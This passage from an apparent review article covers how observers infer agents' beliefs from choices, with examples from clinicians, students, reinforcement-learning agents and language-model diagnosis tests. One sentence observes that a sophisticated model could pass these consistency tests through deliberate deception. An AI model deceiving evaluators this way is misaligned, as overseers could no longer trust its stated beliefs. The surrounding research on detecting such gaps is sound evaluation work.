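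Abaluck and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish a wrong weight from a threshold that varies with the risk factor. A doctor might know that recently hospitalised patients are at higher risk, but see less value in finding their clots. But to explain the error of 10.7 points, the doctor would need a threshold of about 16 per cent for these patients, compared with an average of 5.6 per cent. Such a high threshold is hard to believe for a condition that can kill within hours. It is more plausible that doctors see less value in treating patients with Alzheimer's disease, which Abaluck and colleagues mention as a possible exception.

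The doctors may never have seen the history, and this possibility is harder to rule out. Insurance claims can list a hospital stay that an emergency doctor doesn't know about. Abaluck and colleagues say they cannot distinguish missing information from a mistaken belief about what that information implies.

They also estimate that 84 per cent of doctors scan too readily, because their thresholds are below the level at which benefits equal costs. This estimate depends heavily on how often scans find clots that aren't there. It assumes a false positive rate of 4 per cent, taken from a single medical study, which puts the best threshold at 6.2 per cent. If the rate is 3 per cent, the share of doctors who scan too readily falls to 67 per cent, and with no false positives it falls to 10 per cent. As with the hospitals, a doctor's threshold could also appear low because of a mistaken belief, in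 this case that every patient's risk is higher than it is.

The result about weights is less sensitive to these assumptions. In a simulation, correcting the weights increased the number of positive scans from 5,019 to 7,526, or to 6,872 when the researchers estimated the weights on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The net benefit of scanning rose from $13.5 million to $49.1 million, or to $41.6 million in the stricter test. Raising every low threshold to the best level without correcting the weights produced a net benefit of only $21.4 million.

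### Doctors who know the guideline and depart from it

A doctor who has never heard of a guideline needs different help from one who knows it and disagrees. Several of the same researchers tried to tell these cases apart in the treatment of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Anticoagulant drugs such as warfarin prevent some of these strokes but can cause severe bleeding. An influential guideline uses the CHADS2 score, which gives patients one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being at least 75, and two points for an earlier stroke.

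Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, searched doctors' notes by computer to find when each doctor first mentioned the guideline. After that, doctors' prescriptions moved closer to the guideline but still often departed from it. The researchers used eight randomised trials to estimate how much different kinds of patients benefit, and concluded that measurable differences in benefit did not justify most departures. Stricter adherence could prevent 24 per cent more strokes, a much larger gain than making more doctors aware of the guideline would bring.

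They became much less confident of this conclusion when they examined bleeding more closely. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025), in *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, compared the trial patients with about 112,000 patients in the American health system for veterans, using records from 2002 to 2013. The average estimated reduction in stroke risk was similar, at 4.4 percentage points in the trials and 4.1 among the veterans. But the risk of bleeding without the drug was 2.7 per cent in the trials and 5.0 per cent among the veterans. The veterans whose stroke risk the drug would reduce most also tended to have the highest risk of bleeding.

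The trials don't settle whether the drug causes more bleeding in patients who already bleed easily. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose there are two equally large groups of patients, and a bleed is as bad as a stroke:

| | High-risk patients | Low-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes prevented per 1,000 | 60 | 30 |
| Bleeds caused, if equal for everyone | 40 | 40 |
| Net benefit | +20 | −10 |
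| Bleeds caused, if proportional to bleeding risk | 64 | 16 |
| Net benefit | −4 | +14 |

A doctor who treats only the low-risk group is treating the wrong group if the harm is the same for everyone, but the right one if the harm rises with bleeding risk. The total number of bleeds is the same in both cases.

Abaluck and colleagues found the same reversal in their data. They compared ways of choosing patients by how many strokes each would prevent for a given number of bleeds. If the harm is proportional to bleeding risk, more than 90 per cent of doctors do better than the CHADS2 score, and following the score can be worse than choosing patients at random. If the harm is unrelated to the stroke benefit, no doctor does better than the score.

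Some evidence from the trials supports the doctors. A higher predicted bleeding risk was associated with more frequent bleeding among patients who received the drug, but not among those who did not. However, the comparison involved only about 4,700 patients, and an analysis across trials was too imprecise to be conclusive.

The doctors' prescribing depended on both the drug's expected benefit in preventing strokes and the patient's risk of bleeding, which fits a belief that the drug does more harm to patients with a higher bleeding risk. A doctor who thought the harm was the same for everyone, but especially disliked causing bleeds, would have prescribed less to all patients, not just to those likely to bleed.

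Patients who bleed easily may differ in other ways, though. Brunetti, Presta and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who do not prescribe anticoagulants to older patients have often decided against them because they doubt the net benefit for people with limited life expectancy. Such a doctor may accept the trial results on strokes over the next year or two and still expect the drug to do little good.

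New trials can also change which beliefs look mistaken. epocrates' *ESC Congress 2026* (2026), a summary for clinicians, describes SINGLE-AF, a randomised trial in patients with atrial fibrillation and an intermediate risk of stroke. Newer anticoagulants reduced clots without clearly increasing major bleeding. Guidelines had advised doctors only to consider the drugs for this group, because no randomised evidence existed. A doctor who expected no net benefit for these patients before September 2026 now looks too pessimistic, but may have judged the earlier evidence correctly. The trial also provides little evidence about the veterans, whose doctors were deciding whether to prescribe warfarin, often to people at higher risk.

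## Recovering an artificial agent's model of its actions

An observer can give an artificial agent a goal, record its choice, reset everything, and repeat the test with a slightly different goal. Nobody can do this with a doctor and a patient. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent is good enough at pursuing such goals, an observer can infer from its choices the probability of every result of every action, to within a known margin. A world model is a set of predictions about what each action leads to in each situation, much like the perceived model that Chan and colleagues attribute to a clinician.

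### Two ways to succeed

The environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, it lands in state s′ with some fixed probability, called a transition probability. The agent can see which state it is in, can eventually get from any state to any other, and always makes the same choice in the same situation.

Imagine a program that runs a simulated transplant ward. The state is an organ offer for a sicker patient, the action is to accept, and the result of interest is that the patient survives the year, which has a true probability of 0.75. The observer gives the program a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

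- accept the next 20 offers for sicker patients, and have at most k of the patients survive;
- accept the next 20 offers for sicker patients, and have more than k of them survive.

Each option begins with a different first move, which does not count towards the 20, so the observer can see which option the program picked. Both options then require the program to accept every offer, so it cannot affect its chances after that first move. Its pick therefore depends only on how many survivors it expects.

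The observer raises k until the program switches, which is the switching-point method again with a count in place of a stake. The table shows the range where the switch happens, for a program that knows the true survival rate and for one that believes the rate is 0.65, like the mistaken clinician in the earlier example:

| k | Chance of at most k survivors, if the rate is 0.75 | Accurate program picks | Chance of at most k survivors, if the rate is 0.65 | Mistaken program picks |
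|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10% | More than 12 | 40% | More than 12 |
| 13 | 21% | More than 13 | 58% | At most 13 |
| 14 | 38% | More than 14 | 75% | At most 14 |
| 15 | 59% | At most 15 | 88% | At most 15 |

The accurate program switches at 15 out of 20, which implies an expected survival rate of 0.75. If the observer asks about 20 declined offers, where the true survival rate is 0.60, the program switches at 12. The observer now knows both expected rates and the difference between them, +0.15. Acceptance rates alone could not reveal the two expected rates, and they revealed the difference only to someone who already knew α and β.

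The inference requires the program to choose between the two options only by how likely each is to succeed. If its training has made it reluctant to aim for deaths, it may avoid "at most 15 survive" even when that is the more likely result. It would switch to that option too late, and the observer would overestimate the survival rate the program expects.

### How close the estimate is

Richens and colleagues do not require a perfect agent. They assume a failure rate δ, meaning that for every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Depth is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. If p is the true transition probability, p̂ the estimate and n the depth, then

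|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each try uses two sub-goals and the first move uses one, so a goal with m tries has depth 2m + 1. The bound then becomes √( p(1 − p) / (m(1 − δ)) ). For a survival rate of 0.75 and a perfect agent, the bound is about 0.10 with 20 tries and 0.04 with 100.

A less competent agent makes the switching point less certain. With δ = 0.5, the program may pick any option that is at least half as likely as the other. In the 20-try example, it could then switch at 14, 15 or 16, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80. Using goals with more tries makes up for this. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 1,000 tries allows the survival rate to be estimated as precisely as a perfect agent does on goals with 100.

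The bound is less useful for rare events. If a complication has a probability of 0.01, the estimate recovered from a perfect agent tested with 100 tries could be off by about 0.01, which is as large as the probability itself. Agents can therefore be competent at fairly deep goals and still know little about rare events.

### What one-step goals reveal

Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent reveals no useful bound on any transition probability if it can pursue only goals that its next action must achieve, such as a patient's survival. Their proof uses an environment in which every action leads to the same results with the same probabilities. Every choice is then optimal whatever the survival rate is, so no set of choices can rule out any rate from 0 to 1.

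This is consistent with perceived optimality, under which a program's choice to accept an offer shows only that it expects accepting to be at least as good as declining. As with the clinicians' acceptance rates, the choice limits the difference between the two probabilities but not their levels.

Deeper goals avoid this problem by making the agent compare an action with a number that the observer sets. A one-step choice could do the same if one option had a known chance of success, as in the lists of bets described earlier, but the theorem does not assume that such an option exists.

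### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose at random. The observer now has to find out how often the agent makes each first move, and looks for the k at which the more frequent one changes. This works only if δ is below one half, since an agent with δ = 0.5 could toss a coin every time and reveal nothing. With m tries, the error is at most

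√( 2p(1 − p)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

For a survival rate of 0.75, 100 tries and δ = 0.1, this comes to 0.07, compared with 0.05 for an agent that never varies its choices.

The extension also covers agents that cannot see which state they are in, even if every state looks the same to them. This is less impressive than it sounds, because after the first move, an agent with unlimited time can satisfy these goals without knowing where it is, by acting at random until it happens to have made the required number of tries. It still needs to know the transition probability to pick the better option, because the goal refers to the true states. As Cifuentes points out, such an agent may achieve a goal without ever learning that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, and every state looked the same, it could achieve them perfectly while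 knowing nothing about the environment.

Cifuentes also simplifies the questions. The original goals formally list every order in which the successes could occur, and 15 survivors among 20 patients can occur in 15,504 orders. The simpler goals offer just two sequences, a run of successes or a run of failures. For example, the observer could ask the program to choose between having r patients in a row survive and having one patient die. With a survival rate of 0.75, the chance is 32 per cent for four survivors in a row, 24 per cent for five in a row, and 25 per cent for one death. A program that prefers the run of four to one death, but one death to the run of five, must expect a survival rate between about 0.72 and 0.755.

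### When the agent's model is wrong

The theorem measures competence in the real environment, so the model it recovers must be close to the truth. The mistaken program in the table shows how the assumption of competence excludes false beliefs. At k = 13, the program picks an option with a 21 per cent chance of success over one with a 79 per cent chance, so δ must be at least 0.73. With 200 tries, it would pick "at most 130 survive", which has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of success, so no agent with this belief could be competent at deep goals.

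The procedure still works on the mistaken program. The program switches at 13, so the observer calculates 13/20 = 0.65, which is the proportion of patients the program believes survive with a transplant. If it also believes that 0.60 survive without one, the observer recovers a perceived effect of +0.05. Richens and colleagues state more generally that if an agent is competent according to its own model, whether or not that model is right, the same proof applies and the procedure returns that model.

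Their experiments illustrate the point, although they designed them to show that the procedure recovers the real environment. They randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents in it on between 500 and 10,000 random steps. Each agent built a model from its own experience and planned with that model. A simplified version of the procedure, which saw only the agents' choices, recovered the transition probabilities with these average errors, over ten agents in each column:

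| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, yet the errors in the models recovered from the well-trained agents were small. Beyond a depth of about 200, harder questions hardly reduce the error, probably because the observer has by then recovered the agent's model almost exactly and the remaining error is in the agent's model itself. An agent trained for 500 steps has tried each action in each state only about five times on average.

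These agents planned perfectly with whatever model they had. Suppose instead that a program correctly believes the survival rate is 0.75 but miscalculates the odds and so switches at 13. The observer would wrongly conclude that it believes the rate is 0.65. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this problem in *World Models in Pieces*. If an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can always construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An observer therefore cannot tell from the choices alone whether bad results come from a wrong model or from bad planning.

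Asking the same question in several ways would help distinguish a belief from a calculation error. A program that switches at 13 out of 20, 65 out of 100 and 650 out of 1,000 probably believes the rate is 0.65, since most calculation errors would not produce the same ratio each time.

Lu and colleagues also prove that no fixed failure rate below 1 can bound an imperfect agent's failures on goals of every depth. They therefore test transitions one at a time. Their method finds the range of probabilities consistent with the agent's choices, and certifies the transition only if the true probability lies in that range. The error bound is much tighter for certified transitions. In one comparison at depth 100, it was 0.0067 instead of 0.0531. In a simulated maze, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when the researchers put both at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops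 when it had to use a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

An observer looking for misperception would be more interested in the transitions that fail the test, but Lu and colleagues make no claims about those because they cannot tell whether false beliefs or poor planning caused the failure. The test also requires the true probability, so an observer who does not know that probability cannot use it.

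### Reading beliefs from the agent's values

With access to an agent's internals, an observer can use more than choices. Many artificial agents learn a number Q(s, a, g) for each state, action and goal, which estimates the total reward that will follow. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, use the standard equation that links these values to transition probabilities:

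Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)].

The sum is over the possible next states s′, r is the reward for reaching s′, V is the value of continuing from there, and γ discounts later rewards. Training normally takes the environment's probabilities as fixed and adjusts Q, whereas Letcher and colleagues hold Q fixed and search for the probabilities that best satisfy the equation.

One goal is often not enough to identify an agent's beliefs. Suppose a patient can end up healthy, disabled or dead, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the case ends there. An agent that values a transplant at 0.6 may expect 60 per cent of patients to be healthy and 40 per cent to die, or 20 per cent to be healthy and 80 per cent to be disabled. A second goal that rewards only health would distinguish these beliefs, because the agent would value the transplant at 0.6 under the first and 0.2 under the second.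 In general, when results are random, the method needs about as many suitable goals as there are states. The goals can all be single-step ones, because the agent's values contain information about magnitude that its choices do not.

If the values are exact, the method recovers the true probabilities. Otherwise, Letcher and colleagues suggest that the result can be viewed as one possible belief of the agent. They trained two agents to drive a simulated car up a hill, rewarding one for reaching certain positions and the other for reaching certain speeds. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other, in squared error, than to the truth. The agents may have learned the same false belief, but the extraction method could also have introduced the same error into both models.

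### Accurate beliefs and unpredictable choices

An agent with no false beliefs about its training environment may still be unpredictable elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) call an agent grounded in an environment if its model gives the true probabilities of everything that follows each decision. A grounded agent is therefore right about the effects of its actions, at least in that environment. They assume that the observer sees what happens after every decision and knows that the agent maximises the expected outcome according to its model.

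In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, although nobody can see which type a patient is. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1. Now suppose the AI has to treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1. The table shows who gets well under treatment 0 and treatment 1, in that order:

| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | In training | Pressure fixed at 1, model A | Pressure fixed at 1, model B |
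|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ill / well | ill / well | ill / well |
| 2 | 0 | ill / well | ill / ill | well / ill |
| 3 | 0 | well / ill | ill / well | well / ill |
| 4 | 1 | well / well | well / well | well / well |
| 5 | 0 | ill / ill | ill / well | well / ill |
| Share who get well | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

The two models make the same predictions about training, so an AI with either model would choose treatment 1 there. If blood pressure were held fixed, an AI with model A would still choose treatment 1, but one with model B would switch to treatment 0. Either-or goals about the training environment would not reveal which model the AI has, because both models imply the same transition probabilities there.

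The models can disagree only about types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never 1 in training. This gives a simple way to derive the bound. Let q be the share of training patients whose blood pressure was already 1, and D the advantage of treatment 1 among them. If treatment does not affect blood pressure, the advantage that the AI sees in treatment 1 under the second drug lies between

qD − (1 − q) and qD + (1 − q).

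Here q is 0.4. All of those patients get well with treatment 1 and half with treatment 0, so D is 0.5, and the range runs from −0.4 to +0.8. Bellot and colleagues report the two ends as worst cases: treatment 1 could seem worse than treatment 0 by up to 0.4, and treatment 0 worse than treatment 1 by up to 0.8. Since the range includes zero, the observer cannot rule out either treatment. If D stayed the same but more than two thirds of the training patients had a blood pressure of 1, the whole range would be above zero and the observer could be sure the AI would choose treatment 1.

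The bound is tight, meaning that some grounded model reaches each end of the range, so only more information can narrow it. An AI is more predictable if it is also grounded in other environments, or if its model is known to lack certain hidden confounders.

Bellot and colleagues also work out what happens when the assumptions are weaker or the change is different. The lowest possible value is −1, which means that the observer has learned nothing about how bad that treatment could seem:

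| What the observer assumes | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded, and the drug fixes blood pressure at 1 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The same, but the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI pursues its own measure of health | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI is grounded, and 90% of new patients have a blood pressure of 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
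| The AI is grounded, and blood pressure changes in some unknown way | −1 | −1 |

The figures in the second row came from random sampling and are slightly too optimistic. Moving a tenth of the probability in the least favourable direction gives −0.6 and −0.9. This row allows for small misperceptions, which widen the range without making it useless. In the third row, the AI's own measure agrees with the intended one for at least 90 per cent of the patients who get well. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that overlooks small differences. For such an AI, the whole range would have to lie above some margin instead of above zero.

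The same limit applies to human agents. Suppose an observer has correctly inferred how much benefit a clinician expects from a transplant for every kind of patient now on the ward. A new drug that alters those patients could still lead the clinician to choose transplants more often or less often, depending on why the clinician thinks transplants work.

### Beliefs about fairness and harm

Some of an agent's beliefs are about what would have happened to the same person in other circumstances. Bellot and colleagues use a definition from the literature that calls a decision fair if the agent expects that the patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Suppose 70 per cent of women get well under a treatment. A grounded agent may believe that all the treated women would have got well if they had been men, or that none would have. The gap it perceives in recovery rates can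 therefore be anything from −0.7 to +0.3. This range always includes zero and has a width of 1, so an observer can never prove from behaviour that an agent thinks its decision is unfair, or that it thinks the decision is even close to fair.

Choices and outcomes say somewhat more about perceived harm, defined as the share of patients who fare badly under the chosen treatment but would have done well under the alternative. If a share E₁ do well under the chosen treatment and E₀ under the alternative, this definition implies that

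max(0, E₀ − E₁) ≤ harm ≤ min(E₀, 1 − E₁).

Bellot and colleagues print a different formula, which fits the share of patients who would do well under both treatments. For the sicker patients in the organ example, E₁ is 0.75 with a transplant and E₀ is 0.60 without one. A program that knows both figures may believe that, in every hundred patients, transplants kill none who would otherwise have lived, or that they kill as many as 25, in which case they save 40 others. Either-or goals would not narrow this range, because they reveal only one survival rate for each action.

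## Comparing choices with what agents say they expect

An observer who can question an agent has a second source of evidence about its beliefs. Manski recommended asking people what they expect because choices alone could not separate their expectations from their preferences. Answers can also be wrong, but usually for different reasons than inferences from choices, so comparing the two can expose errors in either.

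### What an answer adds to a choice

Suppose the clinician in the organ example accepts 50 per cent of offers for sicker patients, 73 per cent for the less sick and 88 per cent for a third group. Many combinations of beliefs, α and β fit these rates. The observer then asks how many patients in a hundred would survive the year with a transplant, and how many without one. The clinician answers 65 and 60 for sicker patients, and 90 and 80 for the less sick. These answers give effects of +0.05 and +0.10, and the logistic rule reproduces the first two acceptance rates only if α = 20 and β = 0.05. Using those values and the 88 per cent acceptance rate, the observer can predict that the clinician expects an effect of +0.15 for the third group.

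Only the answer about the third group tests the inference, because the observer needed the other two answers to find α and β. If the clinician says +0.15, the answer agrees with the choices. If the clinician says +0.02, they disagree, which may be because the threshold is lower for the third group, the clinician knows something about those patients that the records omit, or the answer was careless.

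### Students' expected earnings

Arcidiacono, Hotz and colleagues (2017), in *Ex Ante Returns and Occupational Choice*, measured perceived effects by asking 173 male students at Duke University in 2009. They sorted degree subjects into six groups and careers into six: science, health, business, government, education and law. For each of the 36 combinations, including those with degrees he was not taking, each student estimated the probability that he would enter the career after taking that degree, and what he would earn in it ten years after graduating.

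Subtracting what a student expected to earn in education from what he expected in another career gives the effect he perceived, with no choice rule and no α or β. The researchers later found the actual occupations of 167 of the students, four to seven years after graduation. The table shows the extra annual earnings they had expected, relative to education, in 2009 dollars:

| Career | Average, all students | Standard deviation | Average, those who later entered it | Average, those who did not |
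|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 22,300 | 40,000 | 34,800 | 19,300 |
| Health | 68,100 | 111,000 | 122,600 | 52,400 |
| Business | 89,500 | 110,000 | 90,700 | 84,000 |
| Government | 25,900 | 51,000 | 37,100 | 23,800 |
| Law | 88,800 | 146,000 | 88,700 | 89,500 |

The standard deviations are approximate, calculated from the standard errors of the averages. They are all larger than the averages, so a single perceived effect for the whole group would describe few of the students. Expectations varied partly by degree. Natural science students expected health careers to pay $136,000 a year more than careers in education, while public policy students expected a difference of $22,000.

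Students who went into health had expected more than twice as large a gain from it as the others had. The difference was smaller and less certain for science, and there was little difference for business or law. The students' stated probabilities of entering each career were a better guide to what they went on to do. Those who became lawyers had put their chance of doing so at 39 per cent on average, compared with 15 per cent among the rest. But the students overall had put their chance of a business career at 26 per cent on average, and 44 per cent were in business when the researchers checked.

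Expected earnings also predicted choices when Arcidiacono and colleagues fitted a logistic model to all six careers. If a student expected to earn 10 per cent more in a career, his odds of entering it rather than another were about 15 per cent higher. The figure was nearly the same, 14 per cent, when the researchers replaced the careers students actually entered with the probabilities they had given each career in 2009.

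Someone who likes business might also expect a high income from it, which would exaggerate the effect of expected earnings on choice. Because students also answered questions about other degrees, the researchers could compare one student's answers about one career across six hypothetical degrees, so that his liking for the career cancelled out. A 10 per cent rise in expected earnings still raised the odds by about 10 per cent. As with the exclusion restrictions described earlier, the comparison assumes that the degree changes what a student expects to earn but not how much he likes the career.

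These data also show how badly an inference from choices can go wrong when people care about more than the recorded outcome. Almost five times as many of the students went into business as into law. An observer who assumed that they cared only about earnings, and used the sensitivity to earnings estimated from their actual careers, would infer that they expected business to pay 2.9 times as much as law. In 2009 the students had expected the two to pay almost the same, about $164,000 and $163,000. Those who answered a second survey in 2016 had come to expect business to pay more, but only about 1.5 times as much.

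The 2016 survey also asked 112 of the men again about their future careers. On average, they saw only a 58 per cent chance of working in the career they thought would pay them most, and expected to give up about $30,000 a year as a result, or 14 per cent of the most they could earn. Perceived optimality was therefore false for many of them when the outcome was earnings.

The survey provides less evidence about whether the perceived effects were correct. Among 81 men who reported their earnings in 2016, those who had expected to earn 10 per cent more in their eventual career earned about 4 per cent more, after adjustment for degree and career. In the 2020 journal version, Arcidiacono and colleagues describe the beliefs as highly informative about later earnings. But this comparison covers only earnings in the career each man chose. Nobody observed what the doctors would have earned as teachers,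 so even a perfect match between expected and actual earnings would not have shown that they were right about the difference between the two careers.

### Health and the decision to retire

In *SeaTE*, Giustinelli and Shapiro (2018) used the same approach to study how health affects retirement. They asked older workers for the probability that they would still be working in two and in four years, first supposing that their health was good and then that it was poor. They call the difference between a person's two answers the "subjective ex ante treatment effect", or SeaTE. "Ex ante" means that the person answers before knowing how things turn out.

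On average, the workers said their chance of working would be 28.5 percentage points higher in good health than in poor health at two years, and 25.7 points higher at four. They put their chance of being in good health at 83 per cent in two years and 77 per cent in four. In the 2024 journal version, Giustinelli and Shapiro report that people differed substantially in their expected chance of working in each state of health, and that their answers predicted whether they later worked.

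Asking each person about both states of health avoids the confounding that arises when researchers compare healthy workers with unhealthy ones. If people who enjoy their work also tend to be healthier, researchers making that comparison will attribute some of the effect of enjoying work to health.

The perceived effect in this study differs from a clinician's because the treatment, health, happens to the worker, and the outcome is the worker's own choice. A difference of 28.5 points may reflect both what illness would prevent people from doing and how much they want to work when ill. Giustinelli and Shapiro therefore interpret the same differences both as treatment effects and, within a model of retirement decisions, as evidence of people's taste for work.

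### When paying for an answer changes the choice

The Duke students received $20 regardless of their answers, so they weren't rewarded for forecasting carefully. Experimenters often pay for accuracy instead, but this can cause a different problem if the forecast depends on the subject's own choice.

Suppose a clinician thinks a patient has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the year with a transplant and a 10 per cent chance without one. The clinician accepts or declines the organ, states the patient's chance of survival, and receives $100 minus $100 times the squared error of the forecast. An honest clinician can expect $75 after accepting the organ and $91 after declining it, because the outcome is easier to predict without the transplant. The payment therefore gives the clinician an incentive to decline the organ, even though the clinician believes this makes the patient more likely to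 die.

In *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2026) work out which questions avoid this problem. They cite an experiment on competition by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund, in which subjects did arithmetic in groups of four and earned a bonus for guessing their own rank. When only the winner was paid for the arithmetic, a subject with little hope of winning could gain by doing badly on purpose and guessing last place.

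In their model, an unknown state θ determines the payoff u(a; θ) of each action a. After choosing, the subject reports the expected value of some quantity X(a; θ). The researcher can always reward an honest report without distorting the choice if

X(a; θ) = u(a; θ) + d(θ),

where d(θ) is any quantity that does not depend on the action. The researcher may also rescale the question differently for each action. The subject's expected payoff meets this condition. So does the amount the subject would pay to replace the chosen action with the one that turns out to be best. The probability that the chosen action is the best one usually does not, although researchers often ask for it as a measure of confidence.

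For questions that qualify, a suitable payment resembles the lists of bets Healy describes. The clinician states a probability q that the patient will survive, and a computer draws a random number r between 0 and 1. If r is above q, the clinician wins $100 with probability r. Otherwise, the clinician wins $100 if the patient survives. An honest clinician's expected payment is $100 × (1 + q²)/2, or $62.50 with the transplant and $50.50 without it, so the clinician now expects to earn more by choosing the action they think is better for the patient.

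Pęski and Stewart assume that the subject's action does not change the state, so their results do not directly cover beliefs about effects. To cover them, the state would have to be the pair of potential outcomes, as in Duraj's theory, rather than survival. For a clinician paid according to survival, a question about survival under the chosen treatment would then satisfy their condition. So would a question about the effect, Y(1) − Y(0), but the researcher could not calculate the payment for the answer because one of the two outcomes never occurs. Asking about two other patients, whose treatments someone else has assigned at random, would avoid both problems.

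Asking agents what they expect can also change their behaviour, even when the incentives aren't faulty. Pęski and Stewart cite a study of a repeated game in which paying players for their forecasts affected how they played, perhaps because it made them think differently about the game. An observer who asks a clinician about survival rates just before an organ offer may therefore see a more deliberate choice than usual. The observer can avoid this more easily with language models, by asking for the forecast and the decision in separate conversations that share no memory.

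### Stated probabilities and diagnoses from language models

Yamin and colleagues used separate conversations to test whether language models act on the probabilities they state. In one conversation, a model read a description of a patient and gave the probability of a disease or symptom. In another, it read the same description and diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. The researchers knew, or could simulate, whether the patient had the condition.

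Their first test is whether the stated probability contains all the information about the patient that the decision reveals. Take all the patients for whom a model states a probability of 30 per cent, and suppose it diagnoses the condition in half of them. If 40 per cent of those it diagnoses are ill, and only 20 per cent of the others, its decisions contain information that its stated probability leaves out. In symbols, the action A should be independent of the true state θ once the stated probability p is known:

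A ⊥ θ | p.

This should hold for any agent whose choices depend on the patient only through its stated belief, regardless of its goals or how inconsistent its choices are, so risk aversion would not explain a failure. Alur and colleagues applied a similar test to emergency doctors, using recorded facts instead of a stated probability.

The second test is whether choices move steadily with the stated probability, the condition of cyclic monotonicity described earlier. The researchers sorted the patients into five groups by stated probability and looked for one fixed set of numbers dₐ, each representing how much more action a is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. The model passes if some such set makes

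Σₐ P(a | group) · dₐ

rise, or at least never fall, from each group to the next. With three actions, the test allows deferrals to become more common and then rarer as the probability rises.

The researchers tested four model set-ups from 2025: GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each setting had 200 patients, with five repetitions. The third column of this table gives the average fall in squared error when a statistical model predicted the patient's true condition from the action and the stated probability, compared with the stated probability alone:

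| Condition | Source of the cases | Fall in error from adding the action | Set-ups whose choices clearly rose at every change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural heart disease | Hospital heart tracings | 16% | 3 of 4 |
| Diabetes or prediabetes | US telephone health survey | 8% | 0 of 4 |
| Colic in crying infants | Expert's probability model | 5% | 4 of 4 |
| Fever in children | Expert's probability model | 2% | 2 of 4 |

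All 16 combinations of set-up and condition failed the first test on a direct statistical measure of dependence, but many of the failures were small. Adding the action clearly improved the predictions in only eight combinations. Averaged over the four conditions, the error fell by 15 per cent for Llama and by 5 or 6 per cent for the other three set-ups. The average reduction for diabetes came almost entirely from Llama, whose error fell by about 30 per cent, while the error for each of the others changed by less than 1 per cent.

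The models did better on the second test. Choices clearly rose in nine combinations, and six more were consistent with choices never moving the wrong way. Only Llama's decisions about fever clearly violated the condition.

The second test is lenient because it places no restriction on what the model wants. A model could pass even if it diagnosed heart disease less often as its stated probability of the disease rose, since the researchers would find a set of dₐ in which ruling out the disease is worth more when the patient is ill. This is the mirror image described in the section on beliefs and wants, and the observer again has to exclude it by assumption.

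Passing both tests means that some nearly rational agent who truly held the stated beliefs could have produced the same data. Yamin and colleagues prove that no stricter test is possible for an observer who sees only these answers and decisions and doesn't know what the agent wants. They compare a pass to a failed attempt to disprove the model's statement, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass the tests through deliberate deception.

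The stated probabilities were not always stable either. The researchers asked the question again with a note that they would score the answer by its squared error, which should not affect an honest report. Llama's answers shifted by 22 percentage points (root mean square), about twice as much as they varied between repeats of the original question. With high reasoning, GPT-5's answers shifted by 7 points, no more than they varied between repeats.

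### One belief behind sixteen answers

An answer to a single question is a noisy measurement, whether it is a probability or a decision. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, therefore asked each model for 16 responses about the same case and tested whether one hidden number could account for all of them. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** Does a patient from a US health survey have chronic kidney disease, and should a doctor screen for it?
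- **Werewolf.** In this party game, some players secretly have the role of werewolf. The model reads a transcript and judges whether a particular player is one.
- **Experiments.** The model reads the two conditions of a real social science experiment and judges whether the average response will be higher in condition A than in condition B.

Three of the responses were judgements of probability, one as a number and two on five-point scales. The other 13 were decisions. For one, the model was asked only what to do. The other 12 covered four different stakes, each presented in three ways. For example, a model might be told to screen if the chance of disease is at least 20 per cent, that a missed case is four times as bad as a needless screening, or that a bet gains four points if the patient is ill and loses one if not. These instructions are equivalent for an agent that maximises its expected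 score.

The hidden number z, between 0 and 1, is the model's degree of belief. Each decision j then follows a version of the logistic rule:

logit P(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0.

Here αⱼ and βⱼ are the intercept and slope for that question, not the sensitivity and threshold they denote elsewhere. The model acts half the time when logit(z) equals −αⱼ/βⱼ. Requiring a positive slope rules out the mirror image that Yamin and colleagues' second test permits.

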